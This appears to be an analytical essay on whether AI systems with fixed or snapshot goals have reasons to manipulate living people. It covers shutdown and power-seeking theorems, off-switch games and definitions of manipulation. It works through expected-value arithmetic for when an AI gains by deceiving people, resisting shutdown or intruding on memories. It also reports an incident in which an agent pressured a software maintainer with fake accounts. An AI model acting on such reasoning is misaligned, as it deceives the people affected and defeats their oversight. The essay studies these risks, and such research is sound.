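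To score the mace opponent, the AI must predict what a player would buy who has learned about maces but still ranks the weapons as before. It has never met such a player. Everyone who faced the mace came away with both changes, and everyone who faced the longsword came away with neither. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20. Two explanations then fit all the AI's data:

| Opponent and ranking | Does it occur? | Spending, if ranking decides | Spending, if knowledge decides |
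|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword, original ranking | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Mace, changed ranking | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Mace, original ranking | No | 5 | 20 |

If the AI adopts the first explanation, the method works. If it adopts the second, it expects 20 from the mace opponent even with the original ranking, and it pushes the mace on players just as it would without the safeguard.

The problem is that the ranking and the knowledge have *mutual information*, which measures how much one can learn about one variable from observing another. For the player's knowledge, $K$, and ranking, $R$, it is

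$$I(K;R) = \sum_{k,r} P(k,r)\,\log_2 \frac{P(k,r)}{P(k)\,P(r)}$$

Suppose the AI uses each opponent half the time. With the two swords, every player ends up with the same knowledge, so knowledge gives no information about the ranking and $I(K;R) = 0$. With the mace, there are two combinations, each with probability one half, and

$$I(K;R) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

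One bit specifies which of the two rankings a player has, so the AI can ignore the ranking, use knowledge instead, and never make a wrong prediction about a real player.

In reality the overlap would rarely be perfect, and a few players would face the mace and keep their original ranking. These players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The AI might then decide how to treat all players by studying the artist.

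Carey and colleagues had anticipated the general problem. They wrote that the absence of an incentive is meaningful in practice only if no variable acts as a "proxy" for another. Otherwise, an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control the other. In the game, the AI still has a reason to influence what players know, and doing so also changes their rankings.

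Designers could reset the player's knowledge as well. Holtman found that this removes the AI's incentive to change that knowledge, but that other routes always remain. For example, the AI could choose an opponent who is sure to win and take everything the player owns, so that the player has to buy replacements. Designers could keep resetting variables, but each reset makes the AI worse at its task. Holtman noted that with enough resets, they might as well choose opponents at random.

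Breaking the correlation may be easier. If the game told a random half of the players that the mace is no better than the longsword, and they believed it, some would learn to use a mace without overrating it. Their purchases would provide the data the AI lacked. But the designers must know which two things to separate and have a harmless way to do it.

A snapshot goal can run into the same difficulty. Its definition depends only on last year's residents, but the AI has to predict what those residents would have thought of things they never saw, such as a new kind of reservoir. If its only evidence comes from people who have since spent a year under its influence, it may not be able to tell whether they like the reservoir on its merits or because of what the AI has taught them. If it chose the wrong explanation, it would attribute to last year's residents opinions that it had produced itself,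 and its estimate of the goal would be wrong even though the goal had not changed.

### As if it were manipulating

Tom Everitt, who had helped create the click-prediction design, agreed with much of the criticism but replied that an AI with no control incentive on something may still influence it as a side effect, especially when that thing is statistically related to the AI's score. He and his co-authors had therefore renamed the "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish controlling something as a means from changing it as a side effect.

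Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than this suggested, because when there is mutual information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt acknowledged that there might be subtleties here.

Everitt and Armstrong were partly talking about different things. Everitt's term describes what the AI is trying to achieve. An AI that needs players to overrate the mace has a reason to stop anyone from correcting them, while one that only predicts purchases from what players know doesn't. Armstrong was concerned with what happens to the player, which matters more for protecting living people. The player loses the same match and wastes the same money with either AI.

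Mutual information isn't the only way to get such behaviour. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions to get good scores from a "critic", and the critic only tries to predict the real reward. By the test for a single agent, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, yet it acts as if it were trying to control that state to get more reward. They also say it is still an open question when a system will use one variable as a proxy for another.

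### Measurements on real systems and people

*ELBO_TDS* (2025) offers some reassuring evidence about how stable actual people are. It examines how the data of a large commercial recommender change over time. All the measured features fluctuated, but for most users and items the fluctuations stayed within bounds, and they did not accumulate significantly. In the simulation, by contrast, small changes kept adding up.

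However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. One bound is that most items' average click-through rate over three days has a coefficient of variation below 4, which allows a standard deviation of up to four times the average. The stability also holds only within a "manageable time window". Most importantly, the recommender was running the whole time, so the steady behaviour doesn't show what the same people would have liked without it.

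People may also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who respond to drift in their own opinions by consuming less of what a platform recommends. When everyone else in the network stays passive, a user who adapts by cutting back over time limits the expected drift better than one who follows a fixed policy. Under some conditions the user also prefers this, despite seeing less content. These results come from a mathematical model that assumes the user watches for drift. This kind of response would not protect the water company's customers, who stopped paying attention.

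Chat assistants provide more direct evidence of influence that nobody asked for. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers told language models to improve people's posts without changing their meaning. One test used the model gemma-3-12b-it and 400 posts about feminism. Despite the instructions, the models shifted the opinions expressed in the posts. The direction of the shift was moderately correlated with the opinions the models gave when asked directly (*r* = 0.41), so a model's stated opinion accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in how it slants other people's writing. Designers who test a model by asking for its views would therefore miss much of the effect.

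The study measured changes in text, which may not change what readers think. But an assistant that edits a large share of what people write to one another could change how common different opinions seem in a community without trying to persuade anyone.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) measures how conversations with a chatbot change people's own views. Participants rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade, because they wanted to observe them in their default configuration. They told the models only not to reveal their name or maker. A control group talked to a chatbot about travel. The researchers compared the changes with those from deliberative polls, in which people discuss a policy with one another after receiving balanced information. This comparison is sensible because a change of mind is not a harm in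 itself. Someone who learns a relevant fact from a chatbot ought to change their view, and a standard that counted every change as harm would favour an AI that told people nothing.

Many experiments would miss slower changes. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) criticises most earlier studies for recording only whether a person switched sides or accepted the AI's recommendation. These measures can't show whether an AI strengthens the opinions people already have or gradually weakens their scepticism. A person whose support falls from 9 to 6 on a ten-point scale has changed a good deal, but a study that records only "for" or "against" would still count them as a supporter.

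Influence is easier to expose when it has a purpose. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. An assistant that changes people as a side effect has no hidden objective to reveal, so a warning would have to describe the change itself, which someone would first have to measure.

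## Which reasons to manipulate living people remain?

An AI that changes people as a side effect has no use for the change, so it has no reason to stop anyone from undoing it. It does have a reason if it needs people to believe something. A snapshot or counterfactual goal removes one such need, because nothing the AI does to living people alters its goal. But living people also vote, own land, run power stations and employ engineers, so they can help or hinder the AI's pursuit of its goal, and it may still need them to believe certain things.

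### People who can refuse

Suppose a plan is worth 100 to the AI if people allow it and 0 if they refuse. The AI puts the chance of refusal at 0.4, so the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60. By influencing people, the AI can cut the chance of refusal to 0.1, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 100 = 90. In general, if a plan is worth $V$ and influence lowers the chance of refusal from $q$ to $q'$, the influence is worth

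$$(q - q')\,V$$

Here that comes to 30 points, and the AI gains by influencing people as long as doing so costs it less than 30.

The calculation is the same no matter whose values define the goal. The 100 might come from last year's residents, from Christiano's emulated person or from a slip of paper about postage stamps. Under a live goal, the AI could also raise the 100 by changing what people want. A snapshot goal prevents this, but the AI can still influence the 0.4.

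The AI could influence people without manipulating them. If it explained the plan honestly, the chance of refusal might fall to 0.25, for an expected value of 75. It might also offer a version that people like better, worth 92 with a 0.05 chance of refusal, for an expected value of 87.4. Deception still has the highest expected value, at 90. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that people find out and refuse, the expected value of deception drops to 0.9 × 90 = 81, and the AI offers the compromise. A better liar might face only a one-in-fifty chance, which makes deception worth 88.2, more than the compromise. So the risk of getting caught protects people less as the AI becomes more capable.

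People can affect a plan in ways other than refusing it. If the AI needs a farmer's land, it gains by convincing him that the soil is exhausted. If it needs workers, it gains by making them loyal. If a rival group is building an AI with a different goal, it gains by frightening the public about that group, whether or not the group is dangerous.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general result about a button that switches an AI off. If the AI leaves the button alone, it expects somebody to press the button with probability $g$. If it tries to prevent the pressing, that probability falls to $f$. The proof assumes, among other things, that the AI's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options are available. Under these assumptions, an AI that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing. The example above is the case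 where $g = 0.4$ and $f = 0.1$.

Another of Thornley's theorems shows that a sufficiently patient agent will accept losses early to prevent a button press much later, and that the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept. An AI that expects a decisive vote in ten years might therefore start working on public opinion now. The theorems don't show that it would choose manipulation, because it might do better by disabling the button or copying itself elsewhere. They also apply only to an AI that knows people can stop it and is able to influence whether they do. Thornley's example of an AI that meets neither condition is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind.

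Thornley also mentions a reason for wanting a button. Designers might succeed in making an AI that serves what people want now, but people might later want something else. The button would let them switch the old AI off and build another. Thornley treats an AI serving outdated wants as a possible accident, but an AI with a snapshot goal serves them by design.

This gives the AI a growing reason to manipulate people, because they have more reason to refuse its plans as their values move away from the snapshot. If the chance of refusal rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the AI gains 60 points instead of 30 by cutting it to 0.1. A counterfactual goal may stay closer to people's current values, but it leaves out whatever they have learned from living alongside the AI, which could well be why they want to stop it.

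### From drives to theorems

The idea that very different goals give an AI similar reasons to act is older than most of the designs discussed here. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from modifying their goals, unless somebody explicitly counteracts these tendencies. He called them "drives".

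Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the thesis of *instrumental convergence*: some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading, because people fill in tax returns without feeling any drive to do so. They do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims. His list of convergent aims has five entries:

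- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- better technology
- more resources

He adds in a note that human beings might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

An AI with a snapshot goal has one main reason left to manipulate living people, which is to keep its goal from being changed. Nobody can change what last year's residents wanted, but an engineer could replace the recording of their values with one made this year. The AI can predict that its successor would then pursue something else, probably with worse results as judged by the old recording. It therefore has reason to persuade the engineers that the old recording is fine.

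Bostrom accepts that an agent with a goal unrelated to people might treat them well if that happened to be the best way to achieve that goal. He warns that the agent's behaviour would change as soon as it expected to do better by other means. The same change happens in the example when the chance of exposure falls from one in ten to one in fifty.

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If a reward function gives the four states different scores, those scores can be arranged among the states in 24 ways. Whatever the scores are, "off" gets the highest one in 6 arrangements and another state gets it in 18, so staying on is the best choice in three quarters of the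 arrangements.

The theorems extend this counting argument to larger worlds. Roughly, if one choice leaves open everything that another does (up to a relabelling of the states) and more, then the first is optimal for most ways of shuffling any reward function. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes power-seeking in this sense as a way of preserving options.

The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in simplified worlds with a finite number of states. They show how many reward functions make a behaviour optimal, but don't determine which reward function a particular AI will have. A snapshot goal is not picked at random from these functions. If the people who define it wanted their descendants to stay in charge, it might be one of the minority for which switching off when asked is best. The theorems are also not about manipulation, and are relevant to it only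 where a person's decision would close off some of the AI's options and the AI can influence that decision.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion from different assumptions. It studies fixed objectives that score an outcome regardless of the actions that produced it. Under the paper's conditions, almost any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to cause a catastrophe, although random or simple behaviour would be safe. The designers could prevent this only by limiting the agent's abilities or by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

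A snapshot goal might supply much of that information, since a brain recording contains far more than a list of someone's choices. The recording helps only if the AI interprets it correctly. Such a goal also gives consent obtained by lying the same score as honest consent, unless the outcome being scored includes how people came to agree.

### How much the objections weaken the case

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices it is more likely than not to make. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave it more options later. He doesn't find a bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that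 the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

The biases Gallow does find, toward leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open, could still matter to living people. People's decisions are hard to predict, and their refusals take choices away from the AI. But these biases may be slight. They mean that an agent with random desires is more likely to favor some choices over others, which is far from showing that it would manipulate anyone.

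Nathaniel Sharadin raised another objection in 2024. Bostrom assumes that resources or survival would "promote" almost any goal, but Sharadin argues that the main philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal don't support Bostrom's alarming conclusions.

These criticisms count against predictions about an AI whose goal nobody knows. The 60-to-90 example needs no such prediction, only a particular plan that people could block, an easy enough way to influence them, and a goal that doesn't count the influence as a loss. Designers who know what is in the goal can check for these conditions without knowing what most other goals would lead to. The example doesn't show how often an AI would face such a choice, which is an empirical question.

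Fourie noted in 2025 that there was little empirical evidence for instrumental goals in advanced AI, but there is more now. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In the institute's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 and most of the other models they tested often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where the models said, when asked separately,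 that it would harm real people.

The incident shows that current systems sometimes pressure a person who is blocking a task. It can't show how an AI with a snapshot goal would behave, because none of these systems had one. The models' motives are less clear, because Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The gap between what the models said and what they did also suggests that captured values might not protect the living, since an AI may be able to say what people would object to without that knowledge guiding its actions.

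### Living people as witnesses

An AI with a snapshot goal also has a reason to take an interest in people who couldn't obstruct it. It needs to know what the people who define its goal valued, and its recordings of them may be incomplete. Some living people are those same people, a year or ten years older, and others knew them. Their memories, letters and habits are evidence of what the goal is.

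This gives the AI a reason to keep the evidence accurate. If it convinced a woman that she had always loved reservoirs, it would damage its best source on what she thought last year. But this reason applies only to evidence about the snapshot. The AI could still lie to her about which valley the next reservoir will flood, because her beliefs about that aren't evidence of what she thought last year. It might also have reason to keep old friends apart until it has questioned them, since people who reminisce together can alter one another's memories.

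Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warned that an AI seeking information about its goal might interrogate people by force. A small calculation shows when it would gain by doing so. Suppose the AI must choose between a reservoir and a pipeline. It thinks there is a 0.7 chance that last year's residents would have preferred the pipeline. The option they preferred scores 100 and the other scores 60. If the AI builds the pipeline without asking anyone, it can expect

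$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 60 = 88$$

The AI could interview a resident whose recollection is right 80% of the time. Its best choice would then be to follow her answer, for an expected score of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. Or it could read her memories directly, against her will, and find out for certain, for a score of 100. The interview raises the expected score by 4 points and the intrusion raises it by 12. The AI will therefore choose the intrusion unless its drawbacks outweigh the interview's by at least 8 points or the goal itself counts against intruding.

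The reason weakens as the AI learns. Bostrom points out that, in standard models, information that will never affect any decision has no value to an agent that doesn't want knowledge for its own sake. Suppose other evidence has raised the probability that the residents preferred the pipeline to 0.99. The AI now expects 99.6 from building it at once. It would build the pipeline even if the resident said "reservoir" in an interview, because it would still be much more likely that she had misremembered. The interview is therefore worth nothing, but reading her memories is still worth 0.4. On these numbers, the AI loses its reason to interview her before it loses its reason to intrude on her memories.

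The reason might never disappear entirely. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count, because each check makes a mistake slightly less likely and no other action would serve its goal better. An AI with a snapshot goal could likewise keep rechecking what the defining people wanted. In practice, other actions would usually serve its goal better, since the goal presumably requires more than knowing what the goal is.

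Once the AI has copied the information it needs, it no longer needs living people to remember accurately, so its reason to preserve their memories delays manipulation more than it prevents it. The AI might question everyone carefully, store the results, and then persuade the same people of whatever makes them easiest to work with. Under a counterfactual goal, their testimony becomes less useful even without copying, because each year they have more experiences that they would not have had in a world without the AI.

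### Does uncertainty make the AI defer?

Many researchers hope that an AI that is uncertain about its goal will let people correct it. The best-known argument for this comes from *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017). A robot is designed to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain how much utility, $U_a$, the human would get from some action $a$. It can take the action, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human approves exactly when $U_a$ is at least zero, the robot never does worse by deferring. It does strictly better if it assigns some probability to $U_a$ being positive and some to it being negative.

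*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a traveller. It believes her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance she approves, and her average utility is then 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

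Neth shows that the advantage shrinks when the assistant is more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. More generally, if the range runs from $-x$ to $100 - x$, with $x$ no greater than 50, asking gains

$$\frac{x^2}{200}$$

The assistant still has a reason to ask whenever $x$ is above zero, but at $x = 10$ a delay that loses half a point would cancel that reason.

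Neth thinks a larger problem is that the assistant may get the traveller's preferences wrong even after asking. It may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that her answer is the opposite of the truth. When the range is −10 to 90, asking is worth about $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so the assistant should book without asking if $\epsilon$ is above 1.2%. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

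| Range of possible utility | Book without asking | Ask first, if answers are always right | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

If the assistant instead has a snapshot goal, the traveller's tastes last year determine what counts as a good booking. When it asks her about the hotel, she answers according to her tastes today, so her answer is only evidence of what she would have said last year. If there is a 5% chance that she has changed her mind about hotels like this one, her answer has a 5% error rate as a report of her earlier tastes, even if she is honest and the assistant hears her clearly. An assistant in the first row of the table should still ask her. In the second row, asking is worth only about 38.5, so the assistant should book without asking.

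Her situation gets worse over time in both respects. The assistant learns more about last year's tastes, which moves it down the table, and her current tastes drift further from them, which raises the error rate.

If the traveller has a real veto, the assistant can't book without her agreement. But it can manipulate her into saying yes whatever she thinks. That is worth 40 minus the effort, so if the effort is small, it is worth more than the 38.5 from asking honestly. In the first row, a manipulated yes is worth only 10, while an honest question is worth 16.7 even with the 5% error rate. An AI that is still very unsure of its goal therefore has a reason not to manipulate the people it consults, because it learns nothing from an answer it has manipulated them into giving. This reason lasts only while their answers could change what the AI decides, and it doesn't protect people whose opinions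 provide no information about the snapshot.

The off-switch result also assumes that the AI values learning. Neth points out that an agent may not value learning if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, since new evidence might mislead it. The assumption can also fail if the agent isn't certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, and exact revision is often computationally intractable. These failures matter for any AI that is supposed to defer because it is uncertain, whether its goal is live or a snapshot.

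Yudkowsky's argument about "fully updated deference" is that an AI that defers only in order to learn will stop deferring once it has learned everything people can teach it. If it still disagrees with them at that point, it will regard them as mistaken and have no reason to let them switch it off. Even before that, it may prefer to study people closely and keep running, since it couldn't use what it learned if it were shut down.

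This argument also applies to live goals, but an AI with a live goal must keep learning what people want, because that keeps changing. If someone objects unexpectedly, she may have changed her mind, which would change the AI's goal too. Last year's wants don't change, so an AI with a snapshot goal can finish learning about them. After that, it can learn from a living person's objection only how likely she is to get in the way.

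## What protections would have to be written into the goal?

If designers want a living person's objection to count as more than evidence of a problem, they have to write her into the goal. They could add a term for her welfare, a rule against manipulating her, a penalty for changing her mind, a term for her power over her own life, or limits based on her own wishes about how she may change. Her mind, autonomy and survival all need protection, and none of these additions protects all three well.

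### A term for welfare

The simplest addition is a number for how well living people's lives are going. Let $V$ be the value that the original goal gives an outcome, $W$ the welfare of living people, and $w$ a weight that the designers choose. The AI then maximises

$$V + wW$$

Including a term for people's welfare in the goal gives the AI a reason to keep them alive, because killing them would eliminate any future welfare. But the term has to refer to the particular people now living, or the AI could replace them with others who are easier to please.

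How far protecting people's welfare also protects their minds depends on what welfare is. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguishes hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. If welfare consists only of pleasant experience, the deception itself doesn't harm a resident who never discovers that the AI lied about the flooded valley. If welfare consists of getting what she wants, the lie harms her as long as she wants the truth, but the AI might be able to remove that desire. An objective list contains things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and could include knowledge and autonomy.

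Some accounts of welfare build autonomy in more firmly. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner counts people's satisfaction with their lives as welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) draws on the "capabilities" approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which holds that a good life requires real opportunities as well as achievements. A welfare term based on either account would count manipulation as a loss. But the AI would have to tell an autonomous judgement from a manipulated one, so the designers would still need to explain the difference.

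Counting autonomy as part of welfare also doesn't give people authority. Suppose the residents vote against the reservoir, but the AI calculates that building it would add 3 to each resident's welfare and overruling the vote would subtract 1, so it builds the reservoir. People who have authority can refuse something that would be good for them, as a patient can refuse an operation that her doctor rightly thinks she needs. *The Veto Variable* argues that an AI with an accurate welfare goal would have reason to keep people alive and well, but could still try to keep them from ever using their power to stop it.

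### What a weight can outweigh

Suppose that misleading the residents does 5 units of harm. With a weight of 0.2, the harm exactly cancels a gain of 1, so any higher weight makes the AI tell the truth about the reservoir. If the lie would gain 50, the weight has to be above 10. In general, a lie that gains $g$ and does harm $h$ raises the AI's score unless

$$w > \frac{g}{h}$$

Designers have to choose the weight before they know how much the AI could gain from lying. They could avoid this problem by capping $V$. If $V$ runs from 0 to 1, as utilities do in Leake's proposal, the AI can gain at most 1 from a lie, and a weight above 0.2 prevents every lie that does at least 5 units of harm. But the AI could still gain nearly 1 from a lie that does 0.01 units of harm, and preventing that lie takes a weight of about 100.

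A very high weight also prevents a good deal of useful honesty. Suppose the AI is considering an honest announcement, and there is a 2% chance that people will misunderstand it and suffer the same 5 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1. A weight of 10, which prevents a lie worth 50, turns this into a penalty of 1, so the AI will make the announcement only if it gains more than 1 by doing so.

A welfare term also lets the AI offset harm with benefits. If deceiving the residents lowers their welfare by 5 units and building them a park raises it by 6, $W$ rises, so the AI can still deceive them no matter how large the weight on $W$ is. Designers could prevent this by giving deception a separate term that nothing else can offset, but that term would need a weight too.

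### A rule with no price

A side constraint rules out an action no matter how much it would gain. Under a rule against manipulation, the AI may not lie about the valley, whether the lie would earn 1 point or 5 million, and building a park doesn't make the lie permissible.

The term "side constraint" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who contrasted such constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the goal of minimising the total number of violations. If designers told an AI to minimise manipulation in the world, it would have reason to deceive ten residents to stop a swindler from deceiving twenty. A side constraint against manipulation would forbid this because it applies to the AI's own conduct.

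The difficulty is risk. Almost anything the AI tells people has some chance of misleading them, and a rule that allowed no risk at all would keep it silent. Suppose the designers allow any action with less than a 1% chance of misleading someone. An AI that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% chance, stays within the rule every time, but the chance that it misleads someone at least once is

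$$1 - 0.991^{100} \approx 0.6$$

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a similar objection to absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006): several acts can each fall below the threshold while their combined risk exceeds it. Designers could apply the 1% limit to the combined risk of everything the AI ever does, but it might then use up its allowance on routine notices and have none left when it needs to warn people about a burst dam. If they instead multiply each risk by the harm it could do and weigh the result against the gain, a large enough gain can again justify the risk.

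A more promising rule would forbid the AI to say anything it believes is false or expects to mislead. Accidental misunderstandings would not break this rule, so the AI could speak freely. But an AI could avoid expecting its statements to mislead, for example by never checking how people understood its last announcement. Designers would have to require it to check.

An AI that optimises hard will also look for the best plan the rule leaves open. If the rule forbids false statements, the AI can mention the flooded valley only on page 400 of a technical appendix. It can also mislead people with true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by telling him about real, recent crashes.

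A rule against manipulation also does not protect people from force. An AI that may not deceive the residents can still tell them what it is going to do and then do it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that coercion leaves a person's judgement intact but gives her only one acceptable option, and that its results may be more certain than those of manipulation. Forbidding only manipulation may therefore push the AI towards coercion. Designers would also need rules against overriding people's decisions and against killing them.

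### Rules that a developer has published

Developers already write protections for living people directly, without deriving them from anyone's past or hypothetical values. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". It also states that humanity should control how people use AI and how AI behaviour is shaped.

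That promise concerns what people do with the models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, addresses the models' own behavior. It says the models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda", while still asking about users' goals and giving critical feedback where appropriate.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates welfare from authority by making the benefit of humanity the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow the specification and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company's reasons are human autonomy and intellectual freedom. This is a sensible response to the reservoir vote, because an AI that pursued people's benefit on its own initiative could overrule them whenever it thought they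 had chosen badly.

These passages don't assign manipulation a weight that a model could trade against other gains, so they resemble side constraints more than terms in a sum. But they don't define manipulation. A model that gives critical feedback is also trying to change what the user thinks, so some criterion has to distinguish such feedback from manipulation.

### Four tests for manipulation

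Carroll, Chan and colleagues organise existing definitions around incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with all of them.

An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Designers can look for incentives with causal diagrams, although it is often unclear what the diagram for a real system should contain. An AI may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, because it had too little data or training to discover that manipulation raises its reward. An AI can also manipulate without such an incentive. For example, a language model may imitate manipulative passages in the novels and web pages it learned from.

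**Intent.** By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One way to test this is to change how people respond to the system. If it adapts to keep its influence over them, the influence was probably part of a plan. If a definition of manipulation didn't require intent, it would cover an AI that did something manipulative once while trying actions at random. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and some philosophers think a manipulator need only be reckless about how he gets what he wants.

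*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that where an AI has no intention of its own, the law could attribute intent to it based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects somebody could have foreseen, as in negligence. Foreseeability is also useful for writing a goal. If an AI can predict that its reliable service will leave the residents unable to judge a plan, it can take that into account even though it has no use for the result.

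Many definitions of manipulation require the influence to be hidden. Smith and colleagues, for example, define AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. They class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person meaningfully agrees to it, and as coercion otherwise. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that a guilt trip is manipulative even when the victim recognises it. Their example is convincing, because recognising a guilt trip often doesn't stop it from working.

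**Harm.** A definition could cover only influence that leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been. This would allow beneficial nudges, such as changing the default on organ donor forms to greatly increase registrations, but it would also allow helpful lies. Someone would also have to decide which changes in people's politics or tastes are harmful, and people will disagree about that.

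The tests give different answers in familiar cases:

| What the AI does | Does it gain from the influence? | Does it plan the influence? | Is the influence hidden? | Does it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about the flooded valley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people lose their homes |
| Supplies water so reliably that residents stop paying attention | No | No | Mostly | Perhaps |
| Makes residents feel guilty until they sign an agreement | Yes | Yes | No | Often |
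| Orders maths exercises so that students learn more | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

A definition that required all four would forbid only the lie, while one that required any one of them would also forbid the maths tutor. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use the tutor to argue against the cautious proposal to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, since a tutor that didn't try to change students' beliefs would be useless.

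The designers of a snapshot goal can define manipulation differently for different purposes. A strict rule could cover planned deception, where the AI's own predictions are good evidence of a breach. The inattentive residents need a different protection, such as a duty to keep them informed, because a rule against manipulation broad enough to cover them would also prohibit almost every useful service.

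### Does the concept depend on free will?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes looks for a precise definition of manipulation that would still hold when a very capable AI searched for ways around it. He suspects that there isn't one, because people's idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will.

In that picture, a person's wants begin inside her and have no earlier cause. People treat an action as truly hers if they trace it to her own will, and as the result of manipulation if they trace it to someone else's. If a man lies about what a button does and his friend presses it, people feel that the liar pressed it through his friend. Empowerment, in the same picture, means that a person gets what she wants.

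People's wants have earlier causes, such as hunger, upbringing and conversation. Byrnes argues that the better an AI can predict people, the less sense it will make to the AI to ask whether a choice was really theirs. It would see their wants as something it can predictably influence, like any other part of the world. An AI that was averse to "manipulation" but also wanted paperclips might then gradually shift people's norms towards paperclips and regard every step as helpful advice. People already do something similar when they write books such as *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which they would not call guides to manipulation.

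Byrnes also considers making the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting, so that it informs them without aiming at any result. This comes close to OpenAI's rule about agendas. He rejects the idea because explaining something new and difficult takes planning, the planner has to care whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want. One commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI aims for people to understand the evidence fully but not to accept the conclusion. If they understood an argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not press them further. This would allow honest teaching, though an AI could abuse it by deciding that anybody who disagreed had not yet understood.

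Other commenters defended the concept. One defined deception without mentioning free will. Under this definition, an AI deceives a person when it communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences. Another proposed that advice benefits the listener, while manipulation benefits the speaker and harms the listener. This also avoids free will, but it makes the concept depend on what is good for people, and it lets the AI lie to them for their own good.

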